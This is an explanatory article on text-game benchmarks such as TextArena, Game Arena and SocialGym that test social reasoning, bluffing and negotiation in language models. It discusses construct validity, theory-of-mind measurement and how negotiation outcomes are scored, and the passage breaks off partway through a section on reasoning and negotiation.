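# Text-game benchmarks of social reasoning in language models: how they work and what their scores show

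## What a text-game benchmark is and how a match runs

A text-game benchmark is a collection of games that language models play by reading and writing text, and a method for ranking the players by their results. Some of the games are familiar, such as chess, poker and Werewolf, and researchers invented others for the purpose. In each game, a program describes the situation, a model replies, and the program extracts a move from the reply. When the rules also let players talk to one another, a model may need to bargain, bluff, keep a secret or work out whether somebody is lying. This is why researchers who study social reasoning in language models became interested in these games.

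### Why games and not question sets

The usual way to test a language model is to give it a fixed list of questions and compare its replies with an answer key. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Kaggle's platform for competitive games, describes two problems with this. The test saturates once the best models all score so near the top that it no longer tells them apart. Questions on the internet also end up in training data, a problem called contamination, so a high score may reflect memory. Harder questions help for a while, but in *TextArena*, Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) doubt that they can help forever, because models may soon be good enough that people cannot write harder ones.

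Models can also be ranked by vote. On the website Chatbot Arena, people read two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The ranking is relative, so there is no maximum score to reach. But voters and language models used as judges apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. People also have trouble judging an answer from a model that knows more about the subject than they do.

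A game still ranks models relative to one another, but the rules, rather than a judge, determine who won. The difficulty comes from the opponent, so the test gets harder as the players improve.

*TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between understanding a game and playing it well. In its strategy game, each model runs an economy and an army entirely through text. In a 900-game tournament of 18 models, the best, GPT-6 Astra, won 96 of its 100 games and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, won 4. To check whether the ranking reflected how well the models read the game, the researchers gave nine of them, from first place to last, a 200-question quiz about real game positions. All nine got between 96% and 100% right. High scores are unsurprising because the quiz tested reading and not strategy, but they rule out the explanation that the losing models could not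 follow the text.

The claim that games have "no ceiling" holds only while some opponent in the tournament can still challenge the leader. Two competent players draw every game of tic-tac-toe, so their results can't show which is better. A model that already wins 96 games in 100 has little room to show improvement until a stronger opponent joins.

Models can rely on memorised material in games too. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that a game like chess is too deep to play by rote, but they found that their models all steered games into the Sicilian Defence. They added a second mode in which games start from 20 popular openings. The overall ranking was similar, which suggests that the models' preference for one opening had not determined the results, although training data presumably covers popular openings well too.

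The most important objection for social reasoning is that the rules show who won but not why. A villager in Werewolf can win because it saw through a lie or because a werewolf made a mistake.

### One match, step by step

In an invented game for two players, a coin is equally likely to be in a red box or a blue box. Player 0 sees where it is and sends Player 1 one message. Player 1 then opens one box and wins if the coin is there. Otherwise, Player 0 wins.

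The environment is the program that holds the game's rules and state. It first picks a box for the coin at random, say the blue one, and stores this choice with an empty list of public messages and a note that it is Player 0's turn. It then writes an observation, a text containing everything Player 0 may see: the rules, the coin's location, and an instruction to put the message in square brackets. The model playing Player 0 writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "[The coin is in the red box.]" The environment extracts the bracketed text, adds it to the list, and passes the turn.

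Player 1's observation contains the rules and the message but not the coin's location. The model playing Player 1 writes that a player who wants Player 1 to miss would name the wrong box, and it ends its response with "[blue]". The environment reads that as a move, opens the blue box, ends the game, and gives Player 1 a reward of +1 and Player 0 a reward of −1.

Real matches run on the same loop. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competition built from TextArena games, defines it formally. At turn *t* the environment holds a state *s*ₜ that no player sees directly. A turn function picks which players must act. Each player *i* reads an observation Ωᵢ(*s*ₜ), the part of the state that *i* may see, and answers with text. Only some texts count as moves in that state. The environment uses the moves, and sometimes chance, to produce a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. The loop repeats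 until the game ends, when a reward function gives each player a number. In the coin game, lying is possible only because Ω₀ includes the coin's location and Ω₁ does not. The turn function can pick several players at once, as in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields and both commit before either sees the other's choice.

Each player receives a single score at the end of a match and no rewards during it. In a game with forty messages, that score does not show which message led to a loss, so operators run many matches and keep the full logs.

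To keep the hidden fact from players who shouldn't know it, Kaggle's version of Werewolf logs every message, vote and night-time action as a separate event with its own list of who may see it. A filter then sends each player only the events on which that player is listed. Because a language model keeps nothing between calls, the prompt for each decision includes the player's whole visible history.

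In TextArena, players usually mark a move with square brackets. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) prints an adapted prompt for one of TextArena's grid puzzles, in which a player types [up] or [left] and receives a description of what happened and an updated map. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game that Wang and colleagues used, a player decides by giving an opponent's number and the word "cooperate" or "defect". The convention matters in games with secrets. If the environment in the coin game had published Player 0's entire reply, the reasoning in it would have revealed the coin. Guertler and colleagues saw something similar when some reasoning models revealed their cards or roles during play. A model that does this loses for a reason that has little to do with how well it bluffs.

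In these matches, a language model always plays through a harness, the code and prompts that show it the game, read its reply and pass on its move. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness. The score therefore belongs to the whole agent, not just the model.

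In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own code for checking whether a move was legal before submitting it. With this code, Flash played the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player TextArena games, using the same prompt for both models. Flash won 56.3% of the matches and Pro won 38.2%. The experiment somewhat favoured the model with the checker, because it removed the lists of available moves that some games normally display. Even so, a leaderboard that lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash" without describing the code around it omits a factor that can change which model wins.

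### Some terms from game theory

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see everything on the board. In a game of imperfect information, players cannot see everything that matters, such as cards or roles. Poker and Werewolf are examples, as is the coin game for Player 1. In Kaggle's version of Werewolf, two werewolves hide among eight players, and everyone argues in plain language about whom to vote out. In Kaggle's poker games, players cannot talk.

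These differences show up in the results. Among the ten models that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at both chess and Werewolf but finished eighth at poker, where it lost money.

Games also differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, such as the coin game, the rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players can gain together but still compete. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do well if they both cooperate and badly if they both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator does best.

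How a benchmark turns points into a final score can push a game from one class toward the other. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma of Wang and colleagues, each player's points are added up across all rounds, then the player or players with the highest total get +1 and everyone else gets −1. If all three players cooperate throughout, they tie and each gets +1. But a player who earns a high total by cooperating and finishes one point behind the leader gets −1, the same as a player who finishes far behind. So a low score might come from poor social judgment or from trying to maximize points when only rank counted.

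The last idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The coin game has one that is easy to compute. Suppose Player 0 names the true box with probability *p*, and Player 1 opens the box that Player 0 named with probability *q*. Player 1 finds the coin if the message is true and it follows it, or if the message is false and it does the opposite, so its chance of winning is

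*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *q* = ½, this equals ½ whatever *p* is, and if *p* = ½, it equals ½ whatever *q* is. So when both players choose ½, each wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If a player chooses any other probability, the opponent can exploit it. For example, if Player 0 always lies (*p* = 0), a Player 1 that always opens the other box (*q* = 0) wins every game.

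In the match above, Player 1 gave a sensible argument and won, but a coin flip would have won half the time, so the single result is nearly worthless as evidence of skill. A Player 1 that sticks to the equilibrium still wins only half its games against the habitual liar. Playing safely and reading an opponent are different abilities, and a leaderboard's win rate mixes them in proportions that depend on who else is playing. A model that is good at spotting liars gains nothing from this in a tournament where nobody lies predictably.

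The safety of playing an equilibrium strategy is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. A mixed-motive game may have several equilibria, some much better for everybody than others. In the Stag Hunt, the textbook example, two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, or each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is one equilibrium and both hunting hare is another, but a player who hunts stag while its partner hunts hare gets nothing. The skill worth measuring here is largely the ability to find out what the other player expects.

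### TextArena

TextArena grew out of conversations between Leshem Choshen of IBM and Leon Guertler of Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), who founded it with Guertler's colleague Bobby Cheng. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports that the first demo, in January 2025, offered 30 of a planned 57 games. It also quotes Guertler as saying that AIs are now superhuman at chess, but none are at negotiation.

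The design borrows from OpenAI Gym, an older standard for connecting learning programs to the tasks they practise on. A short script creates a game by name, resets it for a given number of players and then repeats two calls until the game ends. The first call returns the ID of the player to move and the text that player may read. The second passes the player's reply to the environment and reports whether the game is over. A final call then returns the rewards. An agent only has to accept a string and return a string, so the same loop works with a commercial model, a home-made one or a few lines of ordinary code. Users can also stack wrappers around the environment, which are layers of code that change its inputs or outputs without changing the rules. For example, one wrapper prepares observations for a language model, and another draws the board on the screen.

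People use the same package to train models, since a game that produces rewards can generate as much practice material as their computing power allows. A model may therefore have practised on the same games later used to rank it.

Guertler and colleagues count 57 games in the release that their April 2025 paper describes and 74 by publication, of which 16 are for one player, 47 for two and 11 for more. The appendix marks about twenty of the listed games as not fully implemented, so the number that can be played is in the mid-fifties. Several of the unfinished games would be especially useful for studying cooperation, including the Stag Hunt, the Battle of the Sexes (two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes) and a bargaining game in which the parties can increase the total value as well as divide it.

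The collection had grown to 100 games by July 1, 2025, according to TextArena's package page, and the board game Settlers of Catan was added at the end of that month. Releases then slowed, and the newest version as of May 2026 was *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025), published on October 16, 2025. Lou and colleagues count 145 one- and two-player games, but they count variants separately, so the number puzzle 2048 appears nine times at different difficulties. Their count also excludes nine games in which moves are free text or dialogue, such as Mafia and Codenames. An average score over all of TextArena would therefore reflect skill at board games, card games and puzzles much more than skill at conversation. Anyone interested in social reasoning has to pick games, which Guertler and colleagues make somewhat easier by tagging each game with skills such as bluffing or persuasion.

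Users can run matches on their own machines or enter a model in online play against other models and people. TextArena rates the online players with a system called TrueSkill. A rating is a number, inferred from wins and losses, that predicts how a player will do against other rated players. Guertler and colleagues report 283 models evaluated this way, 64 of them hosted by the platform. IBM Research put the number of games played at over 100,000 when 216 models had entered. All human players share a single entry, named "Humanity". A model rated above this entry has done better than the mix of people who happened to visit the site, some of whom were presumably trying a game for the first time.

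### Earlier and later suites

Programs played text games well before language models could hold a conversation. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, places TextArena after two older platforms: TextWorld (2018), which generates quests from a controlled vocabulary, and Jericho (2020), which uses interactive fiction written for human players. Both mostly test whether a program can find its way through a game world and require little reasoning about what others think.

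Suites in which language models play against each other began to appear in 2023, when Clembench introduced five two-player games. In 2024, GTBench followed with ten games from game theory, and GameBench with nine games, six of them for more than two players. SPIN-Bench, from early 2025, combined single-player planning tasks with five games for two or more players. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the early studies showed that even strong models did badly at games of perfect information and worse at other games. The scores from at least the 2023 and 2024 suites are out of date, because the models tested are several generations old. The games have stayed in use longer, and TextArena took a number of its games from GTBench and GameBench.

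Kaggle's Game Arena opened in 2025 with chess only. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced the addition of Werewolf and poker on February 2, 2026. (GameArena, an academic project from 2024 in which people play three games with a model, is separate.) Kaggle offers far fewer games than TextArena but plays each far more, with 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands for every pair of models and about 31,500 games of Werewolf in all. The MindGames competition of 2025 also concentrated on a few games, with four from TextArena and 944 submitted agents. Playing a few games many times is probably the better way to support a claim about any one skill, because a single match provides so little evidence.

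The newest suites are designed to keep their rankings up to date. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, points out that a one-time game benchmark becomes outdated as models, prompts and environment code change, and that replaying every pairing quickly gets expensive. His ten-game suite, which includes social and language games, instead schedules matches for the comparisons that are still uncertain.

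## Choosing the skill and the games that test it

Anyone building a benchmark for social reasoning has to choose a skill, decide what behaviour would show it, and find games that a player cannot win without it. Bluffing, for example, can be defined as misrepresenting what one privately knows because one expects to gain from being believed. The benchmark would then test whether a player sends misleading messages more often when it stands to gain from them.

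It is hard to find a game that tests the chosen skill. In the coin game described earlier, a Player 0 that chooses its message by flipping a coin wins half its games against any opponent, without any idea of what Player 1 believes. Hardly any game strictly requires the skill, since even a poor player can win when its opponent blunders, so the practical question is how well a player without the skill would do.

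### Construct validity

Psychologists were trying to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, long before AI researchers were. They say that a good test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability of interest.

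Twenty-nine reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

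Several kinds of evidence can support a benchmark's validity. One is coverage of the skill. A negotiation benchmark in which players only divide a fixed sum, for example, doesn't test whether they can find trades that leave both sides better off. Another is whether the benchmark's results agree with those of other tests of the same skill but not with those of tests of different skills. Bean and colleagues also recommend looking at how models fail. Villagers' losses in Werewolf support the claim that the game tests lie detection if they mostly happen because villagers believed a lie, but not if they mostly happen because villagers typed their votes in the wrong format.

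Game benchmarks most often lack evidence that their scores differ from those on other tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that when statistical methods are used to extract a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores, the "capabilities" often turn out to be stand-ins for model size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so a persuasion score that rises with size may reflect general ability rather than skill at persuasion. Kelly, writing for Google, says that mastering diverse games demonstrates proficiency across "distinct cognitive skills", but this claim needs evidence that the skills are distinct.

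### TextArena's skill tags

TextArena's creators wanted to report more than one overall ranking, so they tagged each game with the skills they thought it used. Theory of mind, bluffing and persuasion are the most social of the ten tags. The other seven are for planning, logic, memory, spatial thinking, recognising patterns, judging uncertainty and adapting. Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and using them to predict or influence what they do. According to Guertler and colleagues, each game has up to five tags, each with a weight, and a model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its scores in the games that carry the tag. If *R*₁, *R*₂, … are a model's ratings in those games and *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the weights, the skill score is

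(*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Suppose a model has a rating of 30 in one game and 20 in another, and the weights for bluffing are 0.6 and 0.2. Its bluffing score is (0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 27.5. Swapping the weights lowers the score to (0.2 × 30 + 0.6 × 20) / 0.8 = 22.5, although the model's game results are the same. If a rival scores 25 under both weightings, which model ranks as the better bluffer depends only on the choice of weights.

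The skill scores therefore depend on how the weights and tags were chosen. Guertler and colleagues publish a chart comparing leading models and humans on all ten skills, but their paper gives no values for the weights and reports no test of whether the tags are right. The tags appear to be the designers' judgment, and some of them are debatable. Twenty Questions is tagged for theory of mind even though it is a one-player game about identifying an object. Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker with a known equilibrium, has the same tag, but a program could play it safely by following a short table of probabilities, without attributing a belief to anyone. The dice game Pig is tagged for memory in the paper's list of games but for logical reasoning in its table. Two of the unfinished games have six tags, although the stated maximum is five.

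The tags also overlap. Poker is tagged with bluffing, uncertainty estimation, theory of mind, strategic planning and persuasion, so a model that rises in the poker ratings by calculating odds well gets credit for all five. The ten axes on a skill chart may therefore not be independent measurements, because the same few results can move many of them together.

The tags are still useful for finding candidate games. Treating them as skill measurements would require evidence, and the obvious check is whether model rankings are more similar between two games that share a tag than between two games that don't.

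### How social the suites are

A cruder check is to count the games in which social reasoning could matter much. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reports this count for its own suite and several others, including GAMA-Bench and MAgIC, two earlier collections of multi-player games for language models.

| Suite | Games with more than two players | Of these, games with group dialogue | Hidden-role games |
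|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGym | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| TextArena | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| GAMA-Bench | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| MAgIC | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| MindGames | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| SPIN-Bench | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. The count of one such game for TextArena looks slightly low, because Guertler and colleagues list Secret Mafia and Two Rooms and a Boom, which they describe as a party game with hidden roles. Even with both counted, hidden-role games are a small part of TextArena's collection of more than 70.

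The number of players is an imperfect guide to how social a game is. Haggling over a price is social, though it takes only two people. But two of TextArena's eleven multi-player games are versions of the arcade games Snake and Surround, which TextArena tags only with spatial thinking and planning.

*MINDGAMES* describes a competition whose organisers chose four games to test specific social reasoning skills. The games differ in what each player knows and whether the players' interests align. Colonel Blotto requires predicting how an opponent will divide its troops. The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma requires building trust and noticing betrayal. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and must anticipate how a partner will interpret it. Secret Mafia requires keeping up a deception over many turns. The organisers criticise most suites for assessing social reasoning only indirectly,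 through win rates. Their own leaderboard has the same weakness, and they found that some Secret Mafia rankings partly reflected surviving other players' errors.

### Predicting another player and adapting to one

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are stories followed by questions. In the classic example, from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to distinguish Sally's false belief from the marble's actual location.

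Language models pass many of these tests but then fail when researchers make trivial changes to the stories. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a dilemma posed by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models don't understand mental states and the tests need rethinking and perhaps scrapping. One reason this is hard to settle, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), is that the tests check whether a model's answers match people's answers and pay little attention to how the model computed them. Adding more stories doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

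Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, have a different complaint. When a person correctly predicts what someone will do, we assume that the person will also use the prediction. They argue that we can't assume this about a language model. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and measure it by comparing predicted actions with actual ones. They call the ability to adapt to others functional theory of mind, and measure it by regret, the reward a player missed by not responding in the best way:

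Δ = Σₜ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ).

Here *r*ₜ is the player's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the reward that the best possible response to that partner would have earned.

In their main experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player that chooses at random averages 0 when it could have averaged 1, so its regret is 1 per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions. For comparison, they ran a small program that tries the moves and keeps a table of the results.

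| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B correctly predicted that its partner would play Rock again but still played about as well as a random player, so a failure to predict can't explain its poor play. In another test, the researchers told the newer Llama-3 70B what the partner's move would be. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the table-keeping program, which was not given this information.

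In the last row, the reasoning model adapted very well to a fixed partner, even though it was bad at predicting that partner's moves when asked. It failed at Rock, Paper, Scissors against a slightly more complicated partner, whose moves depended on the model's own in the style of tit-for-tat, and the model's regret rose to 0.906. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, however, it handled both kinds of partner better than the table-keeping program did.

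All of these models are old, and a model from late 2026 might not lose to a player that only plays Rock. But the experiment shows that a model can be good at predicting another player and bad at adapting to them, or the reverse, so a story test is poor evidence of how a model will act. Better general reasoning doesn't necessarily close this gap. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, built interactive experiments around a word game and found that the best reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models on their theory of mind tasks. Researchers still distinguish between the two abilities. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", and *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark specifically for functional theory of mind.

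The case for interactive tests is therefore fairly strong, since repeated games score how a player uses its predictions as well as the predictions themselves. One objection is that a model playing Rock, Paper, Scissors at random is following game theory, because random play is the Nash equilibrium and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept this standard for a closed system of AI players, but reply that language models mostly deal with people and other agents that play imperfectly, where always guarding against the worst case gives up a lot of reward. That seems right for 100 rounds against an opponent that always plays Rock, but less obviously so for a tournament between strong models, the format most leaderboards use. Riemer and colleagues also concede that prediction alone can be enough when a model only advises people who make the decisions themselves.

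Their framework lets benchmark designers check whether a game requires adaptation. The designer draws two partners at random from the pool, finds the best response to one, and plays it against the other. The average regret per round measures how much a player loses by failing to adjust. In the example above, the best response to a partner that always plays Rock is Paper. Paper has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, so the average is 1. Playing at random does equally badly, so the game clearly requires adaptation.

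Whether a game tests the reading of opponents depends on the opponents as well as the game, which a list of tags doesn't capture. The same check applied to the coin game shows this. If half the pool always lies and half always tells the truth, the best response to one type loses every game against the other, so a player has to adapt to the opponent. Under the same rules, if every Player 0 in the pool mixes truth and lies equally, all responses do equally well and the regret is 0.

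### Whether a win proves either ability

The table-keeping program has low regret, so by this definition it has functional theory of mind with respect to very simple partners. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by the method. However, no win rate can settle whether a model represents other players' beliefs. A more practical worry in richer games is that a player may win without predicting its opponents or adapting to them.

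SocialGym, by He and colleagues, offers the best evidence on this. It ran a tournament of 4,588 matches among ten models, using 22 games in five families. Every model played every role in every game, always against other models. In team games, one model filled all the seats on a side. The game rules decided every outcome. The paper gives the models ratings for the 18 competitive games and reports win rates separately for the four games about cooperation and coordination.

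The table below compares the models' ranking in each family with their overall ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows how well two random halves of a family's matches agree, adjusted for the full number of matches.

| Family | Example | Games (rated) | Correlation with overall order | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
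| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 (4) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Economic | Bargaining | 4 (2) | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice | 4 (4) | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Hidden-role | Werewolf | 6 (6) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | Survivor | 2 (2) | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If a family's ranking of the models differed from the overall ranking only by noise, the correlation should be close to the square root of the reliability. For the bluffing games that would be about 0.95, but the actual correlation is 0.47, which is too low for noise alone to explain. Noise also doesn't explain the result for the normal-form games, which are simple matrix games mostly played without talking. The economic result deserves less weight, even though it looks the most dramatic, because it rests on two games whose ratings only distinguish GPT-5-mini from the other nine models.

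These results also provide the check that TextArena's tags lack. He and colleagues also tagged their games by skill, and their "deception" tag covers all six hidden-role games and all four bluffing games. The combined deception rating puts 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall rating, so it adds almost nothing. But models can rank very differently in the two kinds of game. Gemma3-27B comes third in the hidden-role games and last in the bluffing games, while the much smaller Gemma3-4B comes eighth in the hidden-role games and third in the bluffing games. The ten games therefore don't seem to measure a single skill called deception. Kearns's worry about general ability also applies fully to the hidden-role ratings, since they follow overall strength so closely.

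The model that finished last overall, Qwen3-1.7B, came first in three games. How it did so is instructive.

One was the Minority Game, in which five players repeatedly choose between two options and score when they pick the less popular one. Random play is an equilibrium, so no strategy beats a random player by much, and finishing first is very little evidence of skill.

Another was Sheriff of Nottingham, a bluffing game in which merchants may smuggle contraband and offer bribes, and the sheriff decides whose bags to inspect. Qwen3-1.7B smuggled in only 2% of its bags. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the others, so it barely reacted to what the merchants did. Stronger models accepted bribes that earned them gold but let the smugglers gain even more, which put them at a disadvantage because the game ranks players by gold. Honesty and constant inspection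 may simply be good strategy here, but if so, a player can win without bluffing and with almost no insight into the other players.

The third was Insider. A group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and one member, the Insider, already knows it and must steer the others without being noticed. The group then votes on who the Insider was. Qwen3-1.7B asked poor questions. Only 16% got a yes, compared with 39% to 71% for the other models, so the Insider usually had to say the word and therefore revealed its role. Qwen3-1.7B's side caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's side, which was good enough to find the word together, caught the Insider in only 26%.

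None of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026. The best were GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, the open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran without their thinking mode. Stronger models might all learn to refuse bribes, and the differences between model families might shrink or change. The lesson about game design depends less on which models were tested, because a single player that wins without the skill shows that the game doesn't require it.

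Designers can look for such cases before they publish a ranking by adding players designed to lack the skill. He and colleagues added a player that moves at random. In the hidden-role games, the median model was rated 205 points above the random player, which corresponds to outscoring it about three times in four. In the normal-form games, the margin was 10 points, which corresponds to outscoring it about 51% of the time.

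They also replayed four games from the same starting positions with the discussion removed. In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. They won only 22% when each model had a private turn to reason in place of the discussion, so the advantage came from what the players told each other. In The Resistance, where players can also learn from each other's team proposals and votes, removing discussion mattered less, raising the hidden spies' win rate from 59% to 70%. That makes Werewolf the better test of conversation. But one villager, the Seer, secretly learns other players' roles and can't report them without discussion. Some of the lost wins may therefore reflect missing information rather than the loss of persuasion or chances to spot lies. Separating these effects would take a version in which the Seer's findings are public and the players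 still can't talk.

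## Scoring negotiation and cooperation

Werewolf ends with winners and losers, so players can be scored by whether they win. A negotiation can leave both sides better off, and a player may bargain well for itself, well for the pair, or badly for everyone. To score a negotiation, designers decide in advance how much each possible outcome is worth to each player. They also choose which payoffs to reward, such as the player's own or the pair's total, and this choice affects which behaviour looks skilled.

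### Putting numbers on a negotiation

Each player in a scorable negotiation has private values, the points it gets for each way of settling each issue. It also has a fallback, the payoff it gets if the players don't reach a deal by the deadline, which is usually a limit on rounds or messages.

Suppose a shop and its supplier must agree on a delivery date and a payment date for an order. The shop cares most about early delivery, and the supplier cares most about early payment. Each sees only how many points each date is worth to it.

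| Issue | Option | Shop's points | Supplier's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | In one week | 8 | 0 |
| Delivery | In four weeks | 0 | 3 |
| Payment | On delivery | 0 | 9 |
| Payment | After 30 days | 2 | 5 |
| Payment | After 60 days | 4 | 0 |

If they have no deal after ten messages, the shop buys elsewhere, which is worth 3 points to it, and the supplier finds another customer, which is worth 2. A player's gain from a deal is its points minus its fallback. Three of the six possible deals would leave one side worse off than no deal. These are the others:

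| Deal | Shop's gain | Supplier's gain | Joint gain | Shop's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, pay on delivery | 5 | 7 | 12 | 42% |
| One week, pay after 30 days | 7 | 3 | 10 | 70% |
| Four weeks, pay after 60 days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Paying on delivery for goods that arrive in a week maximises the joint gain, because each side gets what it cares about most. The shop does better by holding out for 30 days' credit, which gains it 2 points but loses the supplier 4. The four-week deal divides the gains equally, but both sides do very badly. A benchmark would therefore rank a different deal first depending on whether it rewarded joint gain, the shop's own gain or equality. A benchmark that measures only the agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, would score all three the same.

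One common standard of fairness is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The products here are 35, 21 and 1, so the solution is payment on delivery. The product rises with the total gain and falls as the split becomes more uneven.

The calculation is simpler when the only issue is a price. If a buyer would pay at most *v*_B and a seller would accept at least *v*_S, a deal at price *p* gives them gains of *v*_B − *p* and *p* − *v*_S. These add up to the surplus, *v*_B − *v*_S, so the price only affects how the buyer and seller divide it. The product of the gains is largest when they are equal, at *p* = (*v*_B + *v*_S)/2. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses this price as its reference point for haggling between language models. In each round, the buyer and seller simultaneously submit a price and a message, and they make a deal if the buyer's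 bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

Private information makes fairness harder to judge. Suppose the buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, so the even split is at 80. If the buyer knows only that the seller's minimum is somewhere between 20 and 80, with every value equally likely, its best guess is 50, and a fair-minded buyer would aim for 75. This buyer seems slightly greedy when judged by the true values, even though its target was fair given what it knew. *Used Car Salesbots?* therefore also computes the fair price from each side's expectations.

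The agreement rate can mislead too. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a player scores zero if talks fail and negative infinity if it agrees to a price beyond its own limit. Neither player knows whether any price is acceptable to both. When none is, the players should walk away, so a model that always reaches a deal is making mistakes.

A player's average share of the surplus has a different flaw, since researchers usually calculate it only for negotiations that succeeded. A buyer that takes 80% of the surplus but drives away half its sellers would earn 40% of what was available. That is less than a buyer that always settles for 45%, yet it would score much higher on a leaderboard of shares. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tests bargaining in supply chains, reports the buyer's share for completed deals alongside an efficiency measure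 that counts failed ones as zero.

That study also found that when the margin the two sides had to divide tripled from 30 to 90, the buyer's average share rose from 39.9% to 52.7% across three OpenAI models. The share stayed fairly steady for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three, and rose more for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. A benchmark that tested only one margin would have missed this effect. All three models are now at least several releases old.

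### Does reasoning make a better negotiator?

*LLM-Deliberation* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks from 2024 that later negotiation tests followed. In its games, several parties negotiate over several issues. Models that reasoned step by step consistently reached deals, and GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors. The benchmark also includes games with greedy and adversarial players. With more parties, a group's result is a weaker measure of each member's performance, because one greedy player can wreck a deal that the others negotiated well.

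The second benchmark, NegotiationArena, had models trade resources and haggle over prices. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model could substantially change the outcome of these negotiations by sounding desperate or aggressive.

Hakimov and colleagues tested models with reasoning turned on and off to measure how much reasoning before responding helps. The models played three dialogue games, each in English, German and Italian, and the same model always played both sides.

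In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that they value differently. They talk for up to five turns, and then each secretly submits a claim. If the claims conflict, both get nothing. In half of the games, each player's goal is to maximise its own score, and in the other half it is to maximise the combined score. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must move objects until their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they must agree on which items to keep on board a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit.

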